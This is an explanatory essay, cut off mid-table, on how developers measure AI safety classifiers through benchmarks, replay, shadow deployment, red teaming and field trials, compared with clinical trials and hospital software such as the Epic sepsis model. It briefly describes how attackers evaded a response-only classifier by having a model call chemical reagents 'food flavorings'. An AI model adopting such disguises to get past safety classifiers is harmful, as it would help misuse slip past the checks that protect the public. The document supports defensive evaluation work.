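# Shadow deployment and field trials as evidence for AI safety classifier performance

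## Safety classifiers and the ways to test them

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a request, a response or a whole conversation for a defined kind of misuse and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public run classifiers alongside the model, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a well-known example. Developers also train the model itself to refuse such requests, but that training fails often enough that they want a separate check.

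A developer needs to know how much misuse a safety classifier catches and how often it gets in the way of ordinary users. Both are hard to measure because real misuse is rare, the people who attempt it disguise what they are doing, and nobody has read and labelled the production traffic (the requests users send to a released product). Developers therefore combine evidence from fixed test sets, exercises in which people attack the system, and, increasingly, live traffic. In a shadow deployment, the classifier runs on production traffic and the developer logs its decisions, which have no effect on users. In a field trial, the classifier acts on real users' requests and the developer measures the effects, usually against a comparison group. Medical researchers have long debated the similar question of whether clinical trial results hold in ordinary practice.

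### From a score to a flag

A classifier's input limits what it can catch. Some classifiers read only the user's prompt, such as the one built at Google DeepMind to detect cyberattack requests and described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Others read only the model's response, and an exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that led to it. Attackers can exploit a classifier that reads only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. AI agents work through long chains of messages and tool calls, so a monitor's designer must also decide when to check them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield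 and Bibi, 2026) therefore defines a monitor by the part of the record it sees, the points at which it evaluates that record, and the function that produces the score.

The score can come from a second language model or from a probe, a small statistical model that takes the main model's internal activations as input. Probes need very little extra computation because the main model has already computed those activations. In either case, the classifier flags an item if its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests.

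Developers set the threshold in different ways. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, giving the most weight to false alarms on benign requests. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Pramod and colleagues base the choice on how many false alarms human reviewers have time to look at. A test result applies to a classifier at one threshold, so a developer who later changes the threshold needs a new result.

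Many systems chain two classifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast first tier determines only whether content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges the content the first tier passes on. A first-tier flag uses some computing time and the user may never notice it, while a second-tier flag can block the answer, so anyone who reports a flag rate for such a system has to state which tier's flags they counted.

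A flag can block a request, or it can trigger fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that requests flagged for biology on Claude Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Users of some Claude models can switch fallback off, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flag then pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also mentions adding instructions that steer the model's reply, issuing warnings and closing accounts. OpenAI may escalate an account to manual review once its flags pass a set level. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an API customer who doesn't give end users separate identifiers can temporarily lose access for the whole organisation. The effect of a false alarm therefore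 ranges from a slightly weaker answer to a whole organisation losing access.

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the classifier is meant to block. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, as described in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Hardly anyone would call that question dangerous, but Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, including very likely benign requests, as a safety margin. It also plans to keep blocking dual-use work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, so flagging a virologist's legitimate question can be correct under the policy but a mistake from the virologist's point of view. Before anyone can count errors, someone has to define in writing what the classifier should flag and supply reference labels, the judgements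 by experts or a stronger model that the evaluator treats as the truth.

### Five rates from one table

Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Rounded to whole conversations, the outcome looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 |
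| Not flagged | 10 | 9,994,900 | 9,994,910 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 5,000 of 9,999,900, or 0.05%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, here 99.95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 of 5,090, or about 1.8%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.001%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, here 0.0509%.

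A developer can read the flag rate straight off a log. The other four rates all require someone to know which conversations were harmful. A short derivation connects them. Harmful conversations make up a share of traffic equal to the prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its recall, so true flags make up recall × prevalence of all traffic. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of those equal to its false-positive rate. Adding the two gives

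flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Epidemiologists use the same identity to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

The flag rate includes both benign traffic and misuse that the classifier flags, so the false-positive rate can be no higher than the flag rate divided by 1 − prevalence. When misuse is rare, that divisor is close to 1, so a low flag rate guarantees a low false-positive rate. Evaluators can use this bound without labels if they are confident that misuse is rare.

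Recall, by contrast, barely affects the flag rate when misuse is as rare as in the table. If the classifier's recall fell to zero, its flag rate would fall only from 0.0509% to 0.0500%. If it caught all 100 harmful conversations, the flag rate would rise to 0.0510%. Ordinary variation in traffic would hide either change. A classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false-positive rate but catches no misuse. The flag rate does limit recall when misuse is more common than flags. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful and the classifier flagged 0.05%, it would miss at least half of the harmful conversations. In the table, misuse is rarer than flags, so this limit doesn't apply.

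When few queries violate the policy, the flag rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal, so writers confuse them. Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate of their system as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for general readers, presents the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Confusing the two matters little when almost every flag is false, but it would matter much more for a classifier with a broad target, such as all dual-use biology, where many of the flags are correct under the policy.

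Precision is the least reliable measure to carry over from a test set to live use. Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so the relative size of the columns does not affect them. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the proportion of harmful items. On a benchmark of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless items, the same classifier would produce 4,500 true flags and, on average, 2.5 false ones, for a precision above 99.9%. Its precision in live use was only 1.8% because harmful items made up a much smaller share of the traffic.

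Published evaluations show the effect at less extreme prevalences. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether another model's output hid an intention. On one category, when half the cases had hidden intentions, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 99%. At a prevalence of 5%, those figures imply a precision of about 19%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attacked run above a random clean one about 88% of the time. The detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision was 0.4%.

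In the same evaluation, precision at the 2% prevalence was 11.7% when all the clean runs were ordinary ones and 3.9% when all were "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. So the false-positive rate, too, depends on which harmless items the classifier is run on, and the worked example above holds only if the benchmark's harmless half resembles the harmless traffic.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the prevalence problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This is sound practice for comparing monitors, but the rate they allow is just under 10%, which would produce close to a million false flags on the traffic in the table. To judge live use, an evaluator needs recall at a false-positive rate that would be acceptable in the product.

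Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If a human reviews each flagged conversation, the reviewer reads about 57 to find one that is harmful, which a specialist team could manage. The same precision would be indefensible if each flag led to an account being closed.

### The order of testing

A laboratory usually starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled test cases. A benchmark measures how well the classifier separates those cases, but it doesn't measure how often each kind occurs in real use, and it omits cases its builders did not think of. Many benchmarks are deliberately hard. OpenAI tested the misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra on borderline cases derived from production traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. This mixture is useful for finding weaknesses but cannot give the error rate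 in live use. Kramár and colleagues kept separate test sets for random traffic, hard negatives and attacks, so that a good result on one could not hide a bad result on another.

The next method is replay, which runs a new system offline on stored conversations from an earlier release. It shows what the system does with a realistic mix of requests before any user encounters it, but not how users would respond to the new system or what happens in traffic missing from the stored data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast the behaviour of models rather than classifiers. They excluded temporary chats, which a person with something to hide might well prefer, along with business accounts, API traffic and every conversation with a file attached. Replay is also less suited to classifiers that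 read responses, because the stored responses came from the old model. The evaluator has to generate new ones, and the rest of the stored conversation then no longer follows from them.

Shadow deployment tests a classifier on current traffic. *Shadow Deployment*, a page in the documentation for the decision-rule tool ezrules, explains that backtesting uses stored events, whereas a shadow rule runs on each event as it arrives and returns nothing to the caller. For a safety classifier, this shows how many flags it would raise on current requests, but not which harmful conversations it misses or what people would do if it blocked them.

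Only live use shows what happens when the classifier acts, for instance whether blocked users rephrase, give up or complain. Software engineers commonly begin with the kind of release described in arc42's *Canary deployment*, which sends a few percent of requests to the new version, compares it with the old one and sends all traffic back if something goes wrong. A developer can also assign users to the new classifier at random, which makes the comparison fair. Staged or randomised use leaves most questions about rare misuse unanswered, because 1% of the traffic in the table would contain, on average, one harmful conversation.

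The developer's monitoring after launch shows changes in traffic, as well as patterns spread across too many interactions for any single flag to reveal. Anthropic looks for these patterns by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together. But the classifier now runs for everyone, so there is no comparison group. Misuse that every detection system misses is also still not logged.

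Alongside all of these methods, developers use red teaming, in which they pay or ask people to defeat the safeguard. Red teamers most often do this by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its protections. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. Red teaming shows how much skill and time a determined attacker needs, but not how many users are such attackers or what they would try. The attempts are not a random sample of real misuse, so the share that the classifier stops is not its recall on production traffic. But a product with 100 harmful conversations in 10 million provides very few real attacks to learn from, and a red team can supply thousands.

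## Why clinical trial results may not hold in ordinary practice

A classifier that does well on a benchmark and against a red team may still do badly on real users' requests. Doctors face a similar uncertainty about whether a treatment that succeeded in a trial will benefit their own patients. They distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is whether it works under ideal conditions, from its effectiveness, which is whether it works in routine care. *Criteria for Distinguishing Effectiveness From Efficacy Trials in Systematic Reviews* (Gartlehner, Hansen and Nissman, 2006) places the two on a continuum and adds that the same trial can generalise well to one population and poorly to another.

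A trial has poor internal validity if something other than the treatment could explain the difference between its groups. It has poor generalizability, or external validity, if the difference is real but does not hold for other people or in other places. Randomly assigning patients to groups guards against poor internal validity but does not improve generalizability.

### Two purposes for a trial

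Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, argued that researchers often design a trial without deciding what it is for. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, while a pragmatic trial helps a doctor choose between treatments. Their example compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of chemotherapy meant to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. To test whether the chemotherapy has that effect, an explanatory trial should start radiotherapy on day 31 in both groups, so that they differ only in the chemotherapy. A doctor giving radiotherapy alone would have no reason to wait, so a pragmatic trial would start it at once in that group. Both trials could be flawless and still favour different treatments, because delaying radiotherapy may itself do harm.

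A trial's purpose also affects the rest of its design, as the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains. In an explanatory trial, researchers may choose severely ill patients, who have the most room to improve, and exclude those who tend not to take their medicine. They give the highest safe dose and measure short-term changes in the body. In a pragmatic trial, they enrol the kind of patients who would get the treatment anyway. Their analysis includes patients who abandon the treatment, since patients do that in ordinary practice. Schwartz and Lellouch complained that most researchers of their day had taken the explanatory approach without question.

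*The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) asks trial designers to score nine aspects of their trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), according to how closely each resembles usual care. The right-hand column below adapts the nine aspects to a test of a safety classifier.

| Domain | Question about a medical trial | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
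| Eligibility | How similar are the participants to the patients who would get the treatment in usual care? | Which users, products and kinds of conversation does the test include? |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into recruiting participants? | Do users have to volunteer? |
| Setting | How different is the setting from usual care? | Does the test run in the live product or in a separate copy? |
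| Organisation | How do the staff's expertise and resources differ from the usual? | Do more reviewers, or more expert ones, handle flags than will do so after launch? |
| Flexibility (delivery) | Do practitioners have their usual freedom in giving the treatment? | Can staff handle flags and adjust thresholds as they will after launch? |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard do staff press participants to keep to the treatment? | Can users rephrase, change models or leave as they normally would? |
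| Follow-up | How much more closely do staff monitor participants than usual? | Do reviewers read conversations more closely than in normal operation? |
| Primary outcome | How relevant is the main outcome to participants? | Does the main measure concern harm prevented and users obstructed, or only agreement with labels? |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data does the main analysis include? | Does the analysis keep errors, timeouts and conversations that reviewers could not label? |

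One of the tool's worked examples is a trial of early treatment for Bell's palsy, which is weakness on one side of the face. A general practitioner usually diagnoses the condition, but in the trial a senior hospital specialist had to confirm each patient's eligibility, and the researchers excluded anyone with any of a long list of other conditions. Loudon and colleagues suggest scoring the trial 2 for eligibility.

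A low PRECIS-2 score is appropriate when a developer wants to know whether a new kind of probe can detect disguised requests at all, because that question needs a tightly controlled test. Problems arise when designers want to inform a decision about ordinary use but build an explanatory trial by default. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, a 2026 review of 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss, found an average score of 2.93, close to the midpoint. Eligibility scored lowest, at 2.28. PRECIS-2 measures only applicability, so a badly biased trial could score 5 in every domain.

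### Who gets into a trial

Rothwell, a neurologist at Oxford, argued in *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (2005) that medicine neglects generalizability. He found that funders, ethics committees, journals and regulators all concentrated on internal validity. The US Food and Drug Administration did not require a trial's patients to be representative of routine practice, and no accepted guideline explained how to assess external validity. Doctors often could not judge it themselves either. One review of trials that had led the US National Institutes of Health to issue clinical alerts found that the trials had an average of 31 eligibility criteria, of which the main trial reports listed 63% and the alerts only 19%.

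The Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study (ACAS), a randomised trial, shows how much the selection of surgeons can affect results. It tested surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in people without symptoms, and the operation reduced their five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. The organisers accepted only surgeons with good safety records, initially rejecting 40% of applicants, and later barred surgeons whose patients did badly. Rothwell notes that the rejected surgeons probably continued to operate. In the trial, 0.14% of patients died from the operation. In a meta-analysis of 46 case series that surgeons published in the following years, the figure was 1.11%, eight times as high. In the series most comparable with ACAS, where a neurologist also assessed the patients, the operative risk of stroke or death was 4.30%, against 1.50% in the trial. The extra 2.8 percentage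 points of risk would cancel more than half of the benefit.

Selection also happens before researchers apply the written eligibility criteria. Suppose they test a blood-pressure drug in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics. Perhaps only one of the clinic's ten doctors takes part, and that doctor mainly sees young patients whose blood pressure has stayed high despite treatment. The available patients are already unusual, and readers couldn't tell this from the eligibility criteria.

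Researchers can avoid much of this if they try. In GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, they enrolled 90% of the patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no reason to avoid the drug. The death rate in the control group was 13%, about the same as in routine practice at the time. Few other heart attack trials came close to enrolling such a representative group of patients.

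### What an average effect leaves out

Even a trial with ordinary patients and ordinary surgeons does not by itself show what will happen elsewhere. A randomised trial estimates a treatment's average effect among its participants. If the effect varies from person to person, that average depends on who the participants were, and random assignment gives no information about who else resembles them.

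In the European Carotid Surgery Trial, surgeons performed the same neck operation on people who had recently had symptoms. Among patients with moderate narrowing, surgery reduced the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side, counting strokes and deaths from the operation itself, by only 0.9 percentage points. Rothwell then grouped the hospitals by how quickly patients entered the trial after their last symptoms. Surgery reduced the risk by 8.3 points in the fast hospitals and increased it by 5.6 points in the slow ones, though both estimates are imprecise and neither quite excludes zero. The pattern was clearer among patients with severe narrowing, with a reduction of 19.9 points in fast hospitals and 7.6 in slow ones. This makes medical sense, because surgery can prevent a further stroke only if it comes soon after the first symptoms. The median delay was three weeks in Belgium and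 Holland and more than two months in the United Kingdom, so separate trials in those countries would have produced very different results even if all of them were run correctly.

A treatment often depends on conditions that are present in a trial without anyone noticing them. Paying parents to send their children to school, for example, works only if there is a staffed school nearby. A hundred successful trials in districts with schools would be no evidence about a district without one. Anyone who applies a result in a new place therefore needs a separate argument that the necessary conditions hold there, and the conclusion is only as strong as that argument, however rigorous the original trial. A failed replication does not necessarily discredit the first result, because it may reveal a condition that nobody recorded.

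### Re-weighting results for a new population

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formally worked out when researchers may transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that they can only observe. They call this licence transportability. They complain that the literature on external validity mostly lists threats, meaning things that could go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions attracts criticism.

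The simplest case needs only a weighted average. An evaluator divides the cases into strata, which are groups such as plain requests and disguised ones. Let P(y | s) be the rate of outcome y in stratum s in the original study, and let P*(s) be the share of the target population that belongs to stratum s, where the asterisk marks the target. The rate of the outcome in the target is the average of its rates in the strata, weighted by their size:

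P*(y) = Σ P*(y | s) P*(s).

The evaluator has not measured P*(y | s), the rate within each stratum of the target. If each stratum behaves the same way in both places, P*(y | s) equals P(y | s), and the evaluator can use the study's figures instead:

P*(y) = Σ P(y | s) P*(s).

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests that users phrase plainly and 60% of those they disguise. On a benchmark where 90% of the harmful items are plain, its recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If only 30% of the harmful requests in production traffic are plain, its recall there is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The share of harmful requests it misses more than triples, from 8.5% to 29.5%, although the classifier and its threshold are the same. Doctors call a version of this problem "spectrum bias" when it affects diagnostic tests.

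The weights must be each type of request's share of the harmful traffic alone. A developer cannot get them by counting flagged conversations, because the classifier misses more of the disguised requests. In the example, plain requests make up 30% of the misuse but 40% of the misuse that the classifier flags. A developer who knows nothing about the mix can still say that recall lies between 60% (if all the misuse is disguised) and 95% (if all of it is plain), and that it falls by 3.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the disguised share.

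Even that range holds only if each stratum's recall carries over to production. "Disguised" covers many techniques, and real attackers may use better ones than the benchmark's builders did. If the classifier catches only 40% of disguised attacks in production traffic, its overall recall is 56.5%, and no re-weighting of the benchmark results would have predicted that.

Strata can hide differences of this kind in medicine too. Rothwell compares two trials of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, in people who had already had a stroke or a warning of one. Patients in one trial had an irregular heart rhythm and those in the other did not, which nobody would have expected to affect the drug's safety. Yet bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in the trial of patients with a regular rhythm, after adjustment for their recorded characteristics and the intensity of treatment. The confidence interval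 is very wide, from 2.4 to 250 times, but even its lower end is more than double the risk. A doctor who used the results of one trial to predict bleeding in matched patients from the other would have badly misjudged the risk.

The right weights also depend on how the populations differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) discusses a case that requires weighting by P*(z | x), the share of each stratum z among people in the target population who receive treatment x. This matters when the treatment changes which stratum people fall into. A classifier that blocks requests could do that if blocked users start disguising their requests. The developer would then need the mix of requests made while blocking is on, which a shadow deployment cannot provide.

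### Replies from the defenders of trials

Some philosophers of medicine argue that the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials confuses a trial's features with its goals. A claim that a treatment will be effective in ordinary care is a prediction that needs several kinds of evidence, and one trial under realistic conditions does not supply all of them. Some realistic features make the evidence worse. In 1781 Franz Mesmer proposed a trial of "animal magnetism" in which patients would know whether they were getting his treatment or an orthodox doctor's. Patients would have known this in ordinary practice too, but knowing it might well have led Mesmer's patients to report feeling better. A royal commission ran a blinded trial instead and found no evidence that animal magnetism existed.

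Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, likewise warns against assuming that pragmatic trials generalise better. If a trial includes hospitals with very different patients and levels of skill, its average result may be hard to apply to any one of them. These objections are reasons not to treat a high PRECIS-2 score as proof that a result will carry over. They are weaker objections to using the nine questions, which still help an evaluator find the differences that matter.

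Defenders of strict trials also argue that internal validity has to come first, because there is no point in generalising a biased result. Rothwell agrees, and demonstrates the danger with data from the European Carotid Surgery Trial. Some patients assigned to surgery never had it, because their surgeon or anaesthetist judged them too frail. Among the patients assigned to surgery, those who had the operation had less than half the odds of stroke or death of those who did not (an odds ratio of 0.46). Adjusting for recorded characteristics lowered the ratio further, to 0.32. The randomised comparison gave 1.02, or no overall benefit across all degrees of narrowing of the carotid artery. The adjustment had not removed the bias because the frailty that the doctors saw was not in the records. A developer would risk the same mistake by comparing users a classifier had blocked with users it had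 not. Internal validity does have to come first, but it is no reason to expect that a result will hold elsewhere.

Other researchers have tested directly whether records of routine care produce the same results as trials. In 2023, Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results of one such project, RCT-DUPLICATE, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. Before each analysis, they wrote and registered a protocol that copied the trial's patients, treatments, outcome and time frame as closely as the claims allowed. They then matched patients who had started one drug with patients who had started the other, balancing the groups on more than 100 characteristics.

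The correlation between the trreported trial results and the database results was 0.82. Three tests compared each trial with its database counterpart. The two agreed on statistical significance in 75% of cases, the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66%, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance in 75%. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though Wang and Schneeweiss caution that the team devised this split after the fact. The team had also picked trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, so 0.82 is closer to a best case than to a typical one. The results of 30 trials were already known, but the team registered the other two emulations and produced their results before the trials reported. Both emulations agreed with their trials on all three tests.

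A wider survey, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found less agreement. Across 106 pairs of trials and the database studies that copied them, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation between results was 0.58. It was 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the database study closely copied the trial. The database studies did not err consistently in either direction. Two of the poor matches used records in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

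These figures show that data from routine care can often answer a trial's question about patients like those in the trial. They do not show that trial results hold in ordinary practice, because the researchers tried to apply the trials' own eligibility criteria to the records. Wang and colleagues describe a sensible way to go further, in which researchers first reproduce a trial's result from the records and then apply the same method to patients the trial left out. A developer could similarly check logs against a randomised trial on some users before relying on the logs for the rest.

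### How far the comparison with classifiers holds

Classifier tests share several of the weaknesses that Rothwell found in trials. Their populations are selected, since a benchmark contains the kinds of misuse its builders thought of, and OpenAI's replay of stored conversations left out temporary chats and business accounts. Test conditions may also be better than those in live use. A classifier, unlike a surgeon, performs identically on the same input wherever it runs, but the people who handle its flags do not. If specialists review every flag during the test and an overstretched team takes over after launch, the test results may not hold, just as ACAS's results with selected surgeons may not hold in ordinary practice.

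Surrogate outcomes, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, can be misleading in both medicine and classifier evaluation. Fluoride treatment increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but also increased fractures. Drugs that reduced abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack increased deaths. In both cases, earlier observational studies had found that the surrogate correlated with the outcome. A classifier's recall is also a surrogate, because the developer wants fewer people to get dangerous help. A user whose request the classifier flags may still get that help by rephrasing the request or going to another product, so recall could rise without reducing harm.

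The comparison fails because people who want to misuse a model can deliberately adapt to its classifier. They can study whatever the developer publishes about it, and they also learn from each request it blocks. Diseases don't adapt this way, though bacteria that evolve resistance come closest. If attackers disguise their requests more often, P*(s) changes, and a developer who can measure the new mix can re-weight the old results. If they invent a disguise that works better, as attackers did when they had a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", recall within the stratum falls and the formula no longer applies. A developer therefore has to date every recall figure and measure recall again as the attacks change, even if the classifier stays the same.

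## How hospitals test diagnostic software before relying on it

A safety classifier resembles a diagnostic test more than a drug. Unlike a drug, which acts on the patient directly, a test only sorts patients, and any benefit depends on what doctors do with the result. Researchers also judge a test by its recall and false-positive rate, the same measures developers use for a classifier. For about a decade, hospitals have been moving from testing diagnostic software on stored records to testing it on live patients, and a classifier developer could easily repeat several of their mistakes.

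### Clear cases and healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, warned that a study can make a test look better than it is if it draws its sick and healthy participants from too narrow a range. They thought that choosing a broader range of patients and keeping the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment about two tests at the time, a blood marker for cancer and a test for bacterial infection. The problem of too narrow a range became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really differs between groups of patients.

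The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when a patient's fasting blood glucose is above a cut-off, and every measurement has some error. A small error rarely matters for someone far from the cut-off, but it can put someone close to it on the wrong side. A test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When everyone's values clustered around a single average, the test had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters, recall was 98% and the false-positive rate was 1%.

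Their worked example is a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and sore throats. The first study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. A second study, in the general population, finds a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. If a family doctor uses the test on patients of whom 10% have a bacterial infection, the first study's rates imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second study's rates imply 50%. Correcting the first study's precision for the lower prevalence would therefore still leave it too high, because that study overestimated recall and underestimated the false-positive rate.

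A benchmark that compares blatant requests for weapons instructions with recipes and homework questions has the same flaw as the study with orthopaedic patients. The hard cases are close to the classifier's threshold, such as a virologist asking how a virus spreads between animals, or an attacker pretending to be that virologist. A benchmark without such cases will overstate recall and understate the false-positive rate among people who work in biology.

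Ordinary chat is a reasonable comparison group for some purposes, because it makes up most production traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 0.01% of ordinary chat and 5% of harmless professional biology questions, and those questions make up 1% of harmless traffic. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.06%. That may be acceptable for the product, but biologists would receive more than 80% of the false alarms, and the classifier would flag one in 20 of their harmless questions. The developer would need to sample biologists' conversations separately to detect this.

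### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021).

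The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a score threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have not already acted, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

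Much of the gap came from the reference labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that the model produced after a clinician had acted. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. A developer who uses past account bans as reference labels would have the same problem. A new classifier could score well by agreeing with the old system, and misuse that both missed would count as harmless.

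Michigan was only one hospital, and outside tests of the same model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with what Epic had reported.

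The thresholds did not transfer as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Each health system had already tuned the model on its own records. Precision at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. A classifier that used one threshold for a chat product, a coding tool and an API could likewise catch very different shares of misuse in each, even if it ranked requests equally well in all three.

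The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot produce a reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be excluding every conversation on which it timed out.

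Studying the model after hospitals had switched it on could also have distorted the results. The researchers' definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, it would then count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model was switched on, which suggests that the distortion was small. The researchers would still have preferred to run both versions of the model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

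### Silent trials

A silent trial is the medical counterpart of shadow deployment. Researchers run a finished version of the software on live patient data and hide its output from the clinicians treating those patients. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "shadow trial" as another name for this method. Because the clinicians never see the predictions, researchers can compare the predictions with outcomes that the software did not influence.

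*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It tested a model that examined ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. Some infants recover on their own, and others need surgery to clear an obstruction. Doctors may need years of scans, and sometimes painful tests, to tell them apart. The researchers trained the model on past scans and counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery.

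In a silent trial from August to December 2020, doctors treated infants as usual while a separate team ran the model on the images from each visit. The team had set a threshold meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but the model flagged every kidney, obstructed or not.

| Version of the model | Test data | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
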